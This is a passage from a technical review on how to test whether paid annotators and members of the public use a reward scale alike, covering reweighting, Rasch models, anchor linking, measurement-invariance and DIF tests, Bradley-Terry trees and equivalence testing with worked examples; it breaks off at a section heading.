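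HUMAINE has no paid annotators who follow a developer's guidelines, but a developer could add a fourth kind of adjustment, for whether a vote comes from an annotator or the public, and give annotators no weight in the population average. Annotators would then influence the result only through partial pooling. In a simplified case, annotators' log-odds for the hedged answer are known to be 1.0, the public's votes give −1.0, and differences between the groups have a variance of 0.25. With 20 public votes, the sampling variance is also about 0.25, so the estimate for the public is about zero, halfway between the two. With 200 votes, it is −0.82. The estimate for the public can therefore differ from the annotators' view, but it stays close to that view when a response has few public votes.

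This problem is worse for a reward model. HUMAINE compares only 28 language models, so each gets thousands of votes. A reward model scores individual responses, most of which would get no public votes, so a network would have to predict the public's adjustment from each response's text.

The equations also contain no separate unit for each group. If older people chose twice as randomly as everyone else, the model could represent this only by moving their scores for all 28 language models towards the middle. Because the adjustments are added together, the model also can't represent a preference specific to young conservatives unless young people and conservatives each share some of it.

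### What reweighting can correct

Weights can also go directly on the training data. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, call their version Population-Aligned Instance Replication. Each annotator in group $s$ gets the weight

$$w_s = \frac{P_s}{S_s}$$

where $P_s$ is the group's share of the population and $S_s$ its share of the annotators. In their example, half the population belongs to type A, whose members rarely find a tweet offensive, and half to type B, whose members often do. The annotators for each tweet are six of type A and three of type B, so the weights are 0.75 and 1.5. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so the researcher keeps each type A label as it is and includes each type B label twice.

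Eckman and colleagues tested this by simulating annotators for 3,000 real tweets. A classifier trained on the unbalanced labels was less accurate at estimating the probability that people would find a tweet offensive, and its error grew with the difference between the two types of annotators. Duplicating the labels brought the error back to about the level of a balanced sample. Yes-or-no accuracy hardly differed between the classifiers, so a developer checking only accuracy could have missed the problem. For hate speech, which was rare in the data, duplication did not help overall, though it showed signs of helping on tweets that annotators disagreed about.

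The simulation suited the method, because an annotator's type was the only source of differences between annotators. Eckman and colleagues note that weighting reduces bias only if the characteristics behind the weights are correlated with the judgments. It also relies on an older annotator judging as an older member of the public would. Suppose that assumption fails because guidelines tell annotators to favour hedged answers:

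| Age | Share of annotators | Share of public | Annotators choosing the hedged answer | Public choosing the hedged answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 80% | 30% | 78% | 38% |
| 35 and over | 20% | 70% | 68% | 28% |

Overall, 76% of annotators and 31% of the public choose the hedged answer. Weighting younger annotators by 0.375 and older ones by 3.5 lowers the annotators' figure to 71%, which removes the five percentage points that came from having too many young annotators. The remaining 40-point gap between annotators and the public comes from the guidelines, which affect both age groups equally, so no choice of age weights can remove it. Even counting only the older annotators would leave their figure at 68%.

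### Separating the response, the question and the rater

If people rate responses on several questions, a researcher can estimate the effects of the response, the question and the rater separately. The many-facet Rasch model, an extension of work by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, does this with

$$\log \frac{P(\text{rating } k)}{P(\text{rating } k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_k$$

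The position of item $n$ on the scale is $\theta_n$, and $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of getting a high rating on question $i$. The severity of rater $j$ is $\rho_j$, and $\tau_k$ is the threshold for moving from rating $k-1$ to rating $k$. Suppose a response has a position of 1.0, the question's difficulty is zero and the threshold between ratings of 3 and 4 is 0.5. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the log-odds of giving a 4 rather than a 3 are 1.0, so the rater gives a 4 in 73% of the cases where they give either rating. For a strict rater with a severity of 1.0, the figure is 38%. In the model, this difference comes from the raters' severity, and the response's position is the same for both.

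In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues applied the model to 50,070 social media comments. The raters were 11,143 American crowdworkers, who answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting or dehumanising. Kennedy and colleagues point out that raters don't need to agree on a comment, as long as each interprets the questions consistently. A strict and a lenient rater should give different answers, and the model predicts by how much. Screening annotators for agreement, by contrast, might remove one of them.

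Severity can account for a general difference between annotators and the public, for instance if the public gives lower ratings to everything. It cannot account for a dislike of hedged answers in particular, because each rater has the same severity for every response. The basic model also has no separate unit for each rater. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) describes this strictness as deliberate. Researchers in the Rasch tradition keep the model fixed instead of adding parameters to improve the fit, and they treat a poor fit as information about the questions, the raters or the concept.

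### Linking through shared responses

A developer could also fit a separate model to each group and then link the two scales. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes separate many-facet Rasch models for human and language-model raters of text summaries. Scores from separate models are not directly comparable, so linking them requires anchor items, which the developer assumes work the same way in both groups.

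Sachdeva and Boudol link people's and language models' ratings of the hate speech comments. In one analysis, they fixed the comments' positions and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from people, and estimated only severities and thresholds from the language models' ratings. In another, they estimated a new scale from nine language models and shifted the human difficulties by a constant so that the question about sentiment had the same difficulty on both scales. This aligned the zero points but not the units. The milder questions had similar spacing on the two scales, but the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the language models' scale. Changing the unit would not fix this, because it would also change the spacing of the milder questions.

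To estimate the unit from comparisons, the developer needs pairs of responses to the same prompt that both groups judged. Let $d_a$ be the difference between two responses on the annotators' scale and $d_p$ the difference on the public's. The least-squares estimate of the public's unit is

$$c = \frac{\sum d_a d_p}{\sum d_a^2}$$

In the worked example, the completeness pair has an annotator difference of 1.0 and a public difference of 0.5, and the correctness pair has differences of 2.0 and 1.0. The estimate is $(1.0 \times 0.5 + 2.0 \times 1.0)/(1.0^2 + 2.0^2)$, or 0.5. If a new pair has a public difference of 0.75, dividing by 0.5 gives 1.5 on the annotators' scale.

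Anchors that work differently in the two groups can make this calculation badly wrong. If the developer also uses the hedged pair, where the differences are 1.0 and −1.0, the estimate falls to $1.5/6$, or 0.25. The new pair's difference then converts to 3.0 instead of 1.5. With the penalty weight $\beta = 0.5$ used earlier, training to the optimum would multiply the ratio of the two responses' probabilities by about 403 instead of 20. The developer therefore needs to test the anchors before relying on them.

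Even good anchors give a rough estimate if there are few of them. With 100 votes from each group on the completeness pair alone, the estimated unit of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.23, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to near one. With 25 such pairs, the standard error would be about 0.05.

### Overlapping responses and annotator identity

If annotators and the public judge no responses in common, a developer cannot tell whether their results differ because the groups differ or because the responses do. Suppose the two groups judge separate sets of prompts, and the public's log-odds are half as large on average. The public's choices may depend less strongly on quality, or the responses it compared may have been closer in quality.

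A neural network links the two sets indirectly because it scores all responses using the same text features. If it learns from annotators that correct answers score two points higher than wrong ones, it can apply that gap to the public's prompts and estimate the unit of the public's scale. But this works only if correctness matters in the same way to both groups, which is part of what the developer wanted to find out.

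Kennedy and colleagues planned the overlap in advance. Each rater received 26 comments. Six came from a reference set shared across raters and chosen to span the scale from supportive to genocidal, and the other 20 came in groups of four comments, each of which went to four raters. Chains of shared comments therefore connected all the raters. Without these connections, a rater's low scores might have reflected either a high bar for calling a comment hateful or a batch of mild comments. A developer could do the same by giving annotators and the public a common set of responses that covers the whole range of quality, in addition to the responses each group rates separately.

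The overlap helps only if the data record who made each judgment. A group label is enough for estimating the public's overall unit, but estimating a person's severity or consistency requires an identifier that links their judgments. Accurate error margins also require this identifier, because 500 votes from one annotator give less information about annotators in general than one vote from each of 500 people. Xu and colleagues recommend publishing individual annotators' preferences, and mention that HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, at first contained only the average scores of five annotators and later added the individual scores.

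Demographic data cannot replace identifiers. Raj compared PRISM participants' units and offsets with their age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English. Only the relationship between gender and the offset survived correction for multiple testing, and it explained 1.8% of the variance. Developers still need demographic data as well as identifiers, because poststratification requires them. Eckman and colleagues warn that releasing annotators' characteristics, or weights based on them, can raise confidentiality concerns.

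### Rating thresholds as anchors

Ratings of single responses can fix the scale in a way that comparisons cannot. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, consider a model in which people's valuations of a response follow a bell curve with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$. A high $s$ means that people disagree about the response. The probability of preferring $A$ to $B$ is then

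$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fang and colleagues show that comparisons alone cannot identify both the mean and the spread. Multiplying every $r$ and every $s$ by the same positive number leaves the probability unchanged, and so does adding a constant to every $r$. The Bradley-Terry model avoids the first ambiguity only by assuming a fixed spread.

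They then prove that two thresholds resolve both ambiguities. Suppose people also say whether each response is at least acceptable and whether it is good, and the developer places these thresholds at $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the shares of people who place a response above each threshold, and $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

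Suppose the thresholds for "acceptable" and "good" are 0 and 1. If 84.1% of annotators call a response acceptable and 50% call it good, then $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so the spread is 1 and the mean is 1. If 69.1% of the public call it acceptable and 50% call it good, then $z_1 = 0.5$, so the spread is 2 but the mean is still 1. The groups value the response equally on average, but the public is more divided. If a second response had a mean of 0 and the same spread as the first within each group, the first would win 76% of comparisons among annotators and 64% among the public.

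This is more than comparisons could show, but it depends on both groups using the words in the same way. Suppose the public's spread is really 1, but its threshold for "acceptable" is lower, at −1 instead of 0, and its threshold for "good" is higher. The developer, still using 0 and 1, would mistake the difference in standards for a difference in spread or average opinion. If the public's two thresholds are exactly twice as far apart as the annotators', the calculation returns half the true spread, which looks like a difference in scale unit. The thresholds now serve as anchors, so they need to work the same way in both groups, just as anchor responses do.

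Fang and colleagues report better reward models on four datasets with divided preferences. However, they created the threshold labels from the scores of other reward models and language-model judges, because such datasets usually lack suitable human labels. Their proof does not depend on where the labels come from, but the experiments provide little evidence that quick ratings from the public would work as well.

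### When the public answers survey questions

If the public gives ratings instead of comparisons, the developer needs a formula that connects the two. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, worked on a similar problem with 150 Chinese paintings. Fifteen experts, five for each category of painting, rated paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. The comparisons gave more consistent rankings, but in arbitrary units. Zhao and colleagues therefore took paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as anchors, and converted each painting's comparison score $q_i$ into a score from 1 to 5:

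$$\hat{s}_i = 1 + 4\,\sigma(a q_i + b)$$

They chose $a$ and $b$ to match the anchors' ratings. Two different ways of computing scores from the comparisons then differed by 0.157 points on average, compared with 0.282 without anchors. Some of that agreement arises because the method pulls both sets of scores towards the same ratings. The setting was also easier than the one a developer faces, because the same experts supplied both kinds of judgment. If annotators only compare and the public only rates, $a$ and $b$ combine the effect of the question format with the difference between the groups. Separating the two requires some people in at least one group, and preferably both, to do both tasks.

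Answers to opinion questions are further removed from a reward. Suppose 80% of the public agree that an assistant should refer medical questions to a doctor. The developer might choose a pair of responses that differ only in whether they make the referral, and assume that

$$\log \frac{P(\text{agree})}{P(\text{disagree})} = \lambda\,\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) + \kappa$$

where $A$ makes the referral and $B$ does not. This link is an illustration and not an established method. The number $\lambda$ converts the reward scale's unit into the survey's, and $\kappa$ is people's tendency to agree with statements whatever they say. If $\lambda = 1$ and $\kappa = 0$, the 80% implies a reward gap of 1.39. If $\kappa = 0.8$, the gap is only 0.59, and 64% of the public would choose the referral in a direct comparison. The survey cannot show which figure is right. To estimate $\lambda$ and $\kappa$, the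 developer needs a sample of people who answer several such questions and also compare the corresponding responses.

Even then, the developer has to decide which prompts the opinion covers, because a survey answer, unlike a comparison, isn't tied to a particular prompt. Someone who wants an assistant to refer medical questions to a doctor may be thinking of chest pain, and may find the same advice irritating when they ask how long a cold lasts.

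## Which tests show whether the scale works alike in both groups?

Every way of joining the two sources assumes that some part of the scale is the same for annotators and the public. In the linking example above, a single anchor pair that worked differently in the two groups doubled a converted score. Developers can test this assumption, and the right test depends on whether people rated responses on several questions, answered one question or chose between two responses.

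### Factor models with more and more in common

When both groups rate responses on several questions, such as how accurate, complete and clear they are, the standard procedure is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, which fits the factor model used for psychological tests to both groups at once. The researcher first fits a configural model, in which the groups share only the factor structure, then a metric model, in which they also share loadings, and then a scalar model, in which they also share intercepts. Some researchers add a strict model, in which the noise also has the same variance in both groups.

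Each restriction can only worsen the fit, so the tests measure how much worse it gets. The usual measure of fit is chi-square, which summarises how far the averages, variances and covariances that the model predicts are from those in the data. Its degrees of freedom are the number of these statistics in the data minus the number of parameters the model can adjust. If a new restriction is true, chi-square should rise by about as much as the degrees of freedom do. A much larger rise is evidence against the restriction.

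Chi-square also grows with the sample. A discrepancy that adds 5 to it with 400 people adds about 50 with 4,000, so in a large study even a trivial difference between groups leads to rejection. Researchers therefore also look at two indices that depend less on sample size. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with a baseline in which the questions are unrelated:

$$\text{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2_{\text{model}} - df_{\text{model}}}{\chi^2_{\text{baseline}} - df_{\text{baseline}}}$$

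A CFI of .97 means that the model removes 97% of the baseline's excess misfit. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) spreads the excess misfit over the degrees of freedom and the $N$ people in the sample:

$$\text{RMSEA} = \sqrt{G}\,\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2 - df}{df \times N}}$$

Here $G$ is the number of groups, and a lower RMSEA means better fit. By the usual criteria, a restriction is acceptable if it lowers CFI by at most .01 and raises RMSEA by at most .015.

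*Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2026) applies these steps to a 13-item questionnaire about how critically people treat AI output, comparing men and women in a sample of 376.

| Model | Shared by men and women | Chi-square | Degrees of freedom | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Structure | 225.99 | 124 | .973 | .056 |
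| Metric | Structure, loadings | 236.39 | 136 | .975 | .052 |
| Scalar | Structure, loadings, intercepts | 248.61 | 145 | .974 | .051 |
| Strict | All of these and noise variances | 275.27 | 158 | .973 | .050 |

Chi-square rises by 10.40 from the configural to the metric model, for 12 extra degrees of freedom. If the loadings were equal, a rise above 21.0 would occur only one time in twenty, so there is no sign that they differ. CFI improves slightly because chi-square rose by less than the degrees of freedom did. Constraining the intercepts to be equal adds 12.22 to chi-square for 9 degrees of freedom, which is below the critical value of 16.9. CFI never falls by more than .001 and RMSEA never rises, so the questionnaire passes every step.

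The last step is less clear than the fit indices suggest. Requiring equal noise variances raises chi-square by 26.66 for 13 degrees of freedom, which is above the critical value of 22.4. But subtracting one chi-square value from the other is only a rough guide, because answers on a five-point scale are not normally distributed. Lau and colleagues report that a test corrected for this was not significant at any step. Their main criterion for invariance was the change in CFI.

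When a developer applies this method to a reward scale, responses take the place of the people in the sample. In a questionnaire study, each person is measured once and belongs to one group, but if both groups rate the same responses, the two sets of ratings are not independent samples. One solution is to assign each response at random to one group or the other. The two halves should then be equally good on average, so if the scalar model fits but the public's half has a higher average score, the public probably rates everything more generously.

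### Testing one question at a time

Factor analysis tests all the questions together, so one faulty question among many may barely change the CFI. This is a serious weakness for a reward scale, because training can exploit a single kind of response that the scale scores incorrectly. Tests for differential item functioning (DIF) instead compare the matched groups' answers to one question at a time.

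Suppose annotators and members of the public say whether a response is helpful, and the developer already has a measure $q$ of the response's quality. One common test is a logistic regression:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 q + \beta_2 G + \beta_3\, qG$$

$G$ is 0 for annotators and 1 for the public. The researcher fits the model with quality alone, then adds the group term $\beta_2 G$, then the interaction $\beta_3\, qG$, and tests whether each addition improves the fit by more than chance would.

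If $\beta_2$ is the only group term that differs from zero, the DIF is uniform, meaning that the groups' log-odds differ by the same amount at every level of quality. With $\beta_0 = 0$, $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = -0.5$, the public has a higher standard than annotators at every level. Half of annotators and 38% of the public call a response of quality 0 helpful, and at quality 2 the figures are 88% and 82%.

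If $\beta_3$ differs from zero, the DIF is non-uniform, meaning the gap between the groups depends on quality. With $\beta_2 = 0$ and $\beta_3 = -0.5$, the groups agree at quality 0. At quality 2, 88% of annotators and 73% of the public say yes, and at quality −2, 12% and 27% do. The public distinguishes less sharply between good and bad responses. If the public's slope is flatter by the same proportion on every question, the likely cause is a difference in the scale unit.

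An older method, the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, divides the responses into bands of similar quality, computes the ratio of the two groups' odds of saying yes in each band, and averages these ratios. It works well for uniform DIF but can miss non-uniform DIF. If half the responses in the last example have quality 2 and half have quality −2, annotators are more likely to say yes in one band and less likely in the other. These differences cancel, so the combined odds ratio is 1, which indicates no DIF.

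The regression carries over to comparisons. The difference $d$ between two responses' scores on the annotators' scale replaces quality, and the group term applies only to the kind of response under suspicion:

$$\log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = (1 + \beta_3 G)\,d + \beta_2\, G h$$

Here $h$ is 1 if $A$ is hedged and $B$ is direct, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 if they do not differ in hedging. The three pairs in the worked example give $\beta_3 = -0.5$, so the public's unit is half the annotators'. They also give $\beta_2 = -1.5$, which measures the public's dislike of hedging. A developer can run the same test for long answers, refusals, answers with bullet points or anything else the guidelines mention.

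### Choosing anchors without knowing which items are sound

Both regressions need a measure of quality or of score differences that is fair to both groups. That measure has to come from other items that are free of DIF, but testing those items for DIF requires further items that are also free of it.

A common solution is to start with all the items as anchors and then remove, in stages, those that fit badly. In the worked example, using all three pairs as anchors gave a unit of 0.25. The public's actual log-odds then differ from the converted ones by 0.25 for completeness, 0.5 for correctness and −1.25 for hedging. The hedged pair fits worst, so the developer removes it and estimates the unit again. The new unit is 0.5, and the two remaining pairs fit perfectly.

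The procedure succeeds here because most of the pairs work alike in both groups. If the developer instead had the correctness pair and three hedged pairs like the one above, the first estimate of the unit would be −0.14 and the correctness pair would fit worst. Removing it would leave three hedged pairs that all give a unit of −1. The procedure would therefore keep the pairs affected by the guidelines and discard the one that both groups judged in the same direction. A negative unit would alert the developer to the problem, but a milder distortion might go unnoticed. Because the data only show which items behave alike, the researcher has to decide on other grounds which are sound.

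Researchers therefore also choose anchors by reasoning about their content. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (Zheng, 2026) does this with American opinion surveys. The usual measure of authoritarianism has four questions about children, such as whether it matters more that a child is independent or respects elders. Black Americans score higher on it than White Americans, yet express more egalitarian views on policy. One explanation is that the questions mean different things to the two groups. Someone may value respect for elders as a family norm without wanting a more authoritarian society.

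Zheng added four anchor questions in each of four surveys from 2008 and 2016. These covered subjects other than authoritarianism, such as enjoyment of complex thinking in one survey and feelings towards Latino, Asian and Jewish people and the alt-right in another. The child-rearing questions have two possible answers, so the model uses thresholds instead of intercepts. A threshold is the level of the trait at which a person switches from one answer to the other. In all four surveys, the tests found no significant difference between the groups' loadings but rejected equal thresholds. In one of the 2008 surveys, constraining the loadings to be equal raised chi-square by 4.6 for 7 degrees of freedom, while constraining the thresholds raised it by 59.7 for 5.

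In most of the surveys, Black respondents chose the authoritarian answer at a lower level of the trait than White respondents did, so raw scores overstated the gap. When Zheng allowed the thresholds to differ, the gap shrank but did not disappear. In one of the 2008 surveys, however, Black respondents needed a higher level of the trait on three of the four questions. An adjustment estimated in one survey would therefore have been wrong for another, and a developer's correction may also be wrong after the guidelines or the survey change.

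The anchors are the weak point of the study. Their thresholds also differed between the groups in three of the four surveys. Zheng argues that anchors need only equal loadings, but equal loadings fix the scale's unit, not its zero point. Zheng also writes that a difference in group averages cannot be distinguished from shifts in the items unless at least one item has equal thresholds too. The anchor questions, which ask about enjoying complex thinking, may also contain little information about authoritarianism. A simulation in the paper recovered the true gap closely, but its anchors were built to measure the trait and to work alike in both groups. The finding that the groups use the child-rearing questions differently is therefore better supported than the estimate of the remaining gap.

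A developer can choose better anchors, because annotators and the public can judge the same responses. Natural candidates are pairs of answers to a factual question, one right and one wrong, since both groups should favour the right answer and guidelines are unlikely to reverse that. These pairs would still need testing, because people who cannot tell which answer is right may choose the better-written one, while a trained annotator with time to look it up may not.

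### Language models as a second group of raters

Researchers can test raters for bias in much the same way as they test questions. Differential rater functioning means that a rater is stricter or more lenient towards some kinds of material than their general severity predicts. Sachdeva and Boudol tested nine language models for it, using the hate speech comments and the many-facet Rasch model described earlier. They kept the scale estimated from human raters and gave each language model a separate adjustment for each of 14 groups that the comments targeted.

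Of the 126 adjustments, 82 were significant. Chance alone would produce about six at the 5% level, or 13 at the 10% level. All nine language models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than their general severity predicted, and most did the same for comments about Jewish people. The models were generally less likely than predicted to give comments about gay people a hateful rating. A single severity for each model would have averaged out these differences.

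Sachdeva and Boudol also reversed the order of the ten questions. For most of the nine language models, this reduced the odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent ratings. The reduction was significant for only four models, whose odds fell by a factor of between 1.31 (MiniMax M2.5) and 1.84 (GPT-OSS 120B). With a factor of 1.84, a model that was equally likely to give either rating would give the more hateful one 35% of the time after the reversal. These shifts came from the order of the questions rather than the comments being rated. If annotators and the public see questions in a different order, a test may therefore find DIF unrelated to their preferences.

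High agreement between raters does not rule out such problems. On the question about violence, the nine language models agreed strongly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .758, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Yet the thresholds between their ratings were out of order, so the next rating up did not consistently require a more hateful comment. Agreement among annotators therefore does not show a developer whether they use the scale as the public does.

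The adjustments are relative to the human raters, whose judgments set the positions of the comments. If people underrate the hatefulness of comments about Muslims, a language model that rates them accurately will appear biased. A developer could run the same analysis with annotators in place of the human raters, the public in place of the language models, and hedged answers in place of comments about Muslims. A significant adjustment would show that the groups differ on hedged answers, but not that the public is at fault.

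### Tests for comparisons

When the data are choices between responses, the developer can compare Bradley-Terry models directly. A likelihood-ratio test takes two models, one of which is a restricted version of the other. The statistic is

$$\text{LR} = 2\,(\ell_{\text{free}} - \ell_{\text{restricted}})$$

where $\ell$ is the logarithm of the probability that each fitted model gives to the actual choices. If the restriction is true, the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom for each parameter that the restriction removes.

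Suppose 200 annotators and 200 members of the public compare a complete answer with an incomplete one, and 146 annotators and 124 members of the public prefer the complete answer. The restricted model gives both groups the same score difference, so it predicts the overall rate of 67.5% for each. The free model gives each group its own difference and reproduces the observed rates of 73% and 62%. The test statistic is 5.5 on one degree of freedom, above the 5% critical value of 3.84, so the test rejects equal score differences.

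The log-odds are 0.99 for annotators and 0.49 for the public. The model fits perfectly if the public has the same scores as the annotators but a unit of 0.49, so these results don't show that the groups value completeness differently relative to other qualities. With a single pair, some unit will always account for the result as long as both groups prefer the same response, so no test can separate a difference in unit from a difference in preferences.

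With more pairs, the developer can fit a third model between the other two, in which the groups share all the scores but the public has its own unit. For $P$ separate pairs, the models have these numbers of parameters:

| Model | Parameters | With three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same scores, same unit | $P$ | 3 |
| Same scores, separate unit | $P + 1$ | 4 |
| Separate scores | $2P$ | 6 |

Comparing the first two models tests whether the units are equal, with one degree of freedom. Comparing the last two tests whether a difference in units is enough to explain the disagreement, with $P - 1$ degrees of freedom. With one pair ($P = 1$), there are no degrees of freedom, so this second test is impossible.

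Suppose the same people also compare a correct answer with a wrong one, and 176 annotators and 146 members of the public prefer the correct answer. Testing both pairs together for equality between the groups gives a statistic of 20.2 on two degrees of freedom, far above the critical value of 5.99. But if the model gives the public its own unit of about 0.5, the statistic falls almost to zero. The data therefore provide no evidence that the groups differ in anything except the steepness of the scale.

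Suppose the comparisons also include a hedged and a direct answer, and 146 annotators but only 54 members of the public prefer the hedged one. The best-fitting unit falls to about a third, and the test statistic against separate scores is 75 on two degrees of freedom, so a separate unit no longer accounts for the difference between the groups. A developer who tested only for equality would reject it with or without the hedged pair, and would not learn that the problem is easy to correct only when the pair is left out.

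These statistics assume that the votes are independent. If all 200 annotator votes on a pair came from 20 annotators judging it repeatedly, or if the same few people voted on many similar pairs, the statistic would be too large and the test would reject too often. The developer can correct for this by resampling people, keeping each person's votes together, instead of resampling single votes.

### Letting the data choose the groups

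All the tests so far compare two groups that the researcher has named in advance. The division between annotators and the public may not be the most important one, however. Annotators in two countries could differ from each other more than either group differs from the public. A method that searches for such divisions comes from Strobl, Wickelmaier and Zeileis (2011), in *Accounting for Individual Differences in Bradley-Terry Models by Means of Recursive Partitioning*. The result is a Bradley-Terry tree, which the researcher builds as follows:

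1. Fit one Bradley-Terry model to everybody's comparisons.
2. For each recorded characteristic, such as age, country or whether the person is a paid annotator, test whether the scores stay stable as the characteristic varies.
3. If some scores are unstable, split the sample on the characteristic with the strongest evidence of instability. For a numerical one such as age, choose the cut-off that most improves the fit.
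4. Repeat the steps within each part until no test is significant.

Each final branch has its own scores. The researcher does not have to guess interactions in advance, so a tree could show that only annotators under 35 favour hedged answers.

Bradley-Terry trees can also group things other than people. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) treats datasets as the judges and recommendation algorithms as the options. The ranking of the algorithms was largely stable across datasets that record the order of users' actions, but on other datasets it depended mostly on the numbers of users and interactions. *Recursive Partitioning Based on Psychometric Models*, a guide to software for these methods, also lists Rasch trees, which search for DIF in questionnaires in the same way.

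Like the simple test of equality, a tree can separate groups that differ only in how randomly they choose, because choosing more randomly shrinks all of a group's score differences. After a split, the developer should plot one branch's scores against the other's. If the points lie near a straight rising line, a difference in the scale's unit explains most of the split.

Trees also need many judgments of the same options, such as when hundreds of people compare the same dozen responses or language models. They don't suit ordinary reward-model data because a typical response appears in only one comparison, so individual responses have no stable scores to test. A developer who wants to use trees has to collect judgments of a common set of responses.

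### When a test finds no difference

In the first example, 73% of annotators and 62% of the public preferred the complete answer, and the test rejected equality with 200 people in each group. With the same percentages but only 100 people in each group, the statistic is 2.8, and the test no longer rejects equality because there is less evidence. A developer who treats a failure to reject equality as proof of invariance will find invariance more often when they collect less data. This is a real danger for pooling because the public sample is usually the small one.

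In large samples, by contrast, the test can reject invariance because of a difference so small that few developers would want separate scales. With 20,000 votes from each group, a difference between 73% and 72% gives a statistic of 5.0 and leads to rejection.

An equivalence test avoids both problems by requiring evidence of similarity instead of difference. The developer first sets a margin, the largest difference that would be harmless. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least that large, and the groups count as equivalent only if the data reject it in both directions. In practice, the developer checks whether a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin, which is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level.

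Suppose the margin is five percentage points. In the example with 200 people per group, the estimated difference is 11 points, with an interval from about 3 to 19, so the groups do not meet this standard for equivalence. The developer could not have claimed equivalence even if 73% of each sample had chosen the complete answer, because the interval would have run from −7 to 7. If the groups really are identical, the developer needs about 1,350 people per group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence on this one pair.

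Few public surveys have the budget to do that for each pair. A developer can get more from the same budget by testing fewer, broader quantities, such as the public's unit or the average shift on hedged answers across 50 pairs. Opposite shifts can cancel in an average, so it makes sense to define categories narrowly enough that the responses in each are likely to shift in the same direction.

The margin should depend on what the reward is for. Around 73%, a difference of five percentage points corresponds to about a quarter of a point on the reward scale. With a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.5$, as in the earlier examples, an error of that size changes the ratio of two responses' probabilities by a factor of 1.6 or 1.7 after training to the optimum. This may be acceptable for tone but not for medical advice. If the developer uses the reward only to pick the best of several answers, an error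 matters only when it changes which answer comes first.

Effect sizes help even without a formal equivalence test. For each kind of response, the developer can report the difference between the public's log-odds and the converted annotator score, with a confidence interval. The change in CFI is also a kind of effect size, but it describes the fit of the whole model. A developer who sees CFI fall by less than .01 still cannot tell whether the reward for a hedged answer is wrong by a tenth of a point or by two points.

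### Testing whether one rater can replace another

A non-inferiority test is one half of an equivalence test, because it guards against a difference in one direction only. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, use one to decide whether a language model can replace a human annotator. They repeatedly draw a random sample of items and three human labels for each. They then replace one of the three labels with the language model's and compute Krippendorff's alpha for the human panels and for the mixed ones. The language model passes if the mixed panels' agreement is not lower by more than a margin, which for panels of three is

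$$\varepsilon = 0.1 \times (1 - R_h)$$

where $R_h$ is the agreement among the humans. At least 95% of the random samples must satisfy this condition.

The test can be used when different people label different items, even if there is no record of who gave which label, so it is practical for crowdsourced data. However, the pooled result can hide a group with different views. In simulations where a larger and a smaller group of annotators held different views, a language model that followed the larger group often passed.

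Omar and colleagues found that a language model can pass a test on the full pool of annotators but fail it within one group. They used DICES-350, a dataset in which people judge the safety of chatbot conversations. Human agreement was .20, so the margin was .08. With panels from the full pool and the best prompt for each model, four models passed: Gemini-3.1-Pro, two versions of GPT-5.6 and the open-weight Gemma-3-12B. When the researchers repeated the test within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

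Failing a non-inferiority test means only that the data did not rule out a loss larger than the margin. A smaller group supplies fewer labels, which leaves more uncertainty about the loss. The three failures could therefore reflect real disagreement with Latinx annotators or too few labels to show agreement. Estimating the loss in each group, with a confidence interval, would help separate the two.

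Passing the test is also uninformative when human agreement is low. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a language model that labelled at random began to pass once human agreement fell below .1, so they recommend using the test only where agreement is at least .2. Several of their preference datasets for images, video and speech fell below .2. MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between text responses, reached .28.

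A developer could adapt the test by replacing one member of the public in each panel with a paid annotator. Non-inferiority would then be the wrong standard, because annotators who were screened for agreement may side with the majority more reliably than ordinary members of the public, and so raise the panel's agreement. Such annotators would pass easily while making the public look less divided than it is. Omar and colleagues also describe an equivalence version, in which a replacement fails if it raises or lowers agreement by more than the margin. That version suits pooling better, because the spread of opinion helps to set the scale's unit. But it measures only whether annotators fit into panels of the public overall. Annotators who favour hedged answers could still pass if only a small share of the items involved such answers.

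## What have comparisons of annotators and wider populations found?

A short search of preprints, PubMed and the web up to October 2026 found no study that tests for configural, metric and scalar invariance between a developer's training annotators and a sample of the public. The evidence comes from related studies that compare trained safety raters with a varied crowd, the public with a model that applies a company's principles, and one part of the public with another. When two groups differ in these studies, they may have different values, understand the question differently, or use the answer options differently (what psychologists call a difference in response style).

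### Trained raters and a varied crowd

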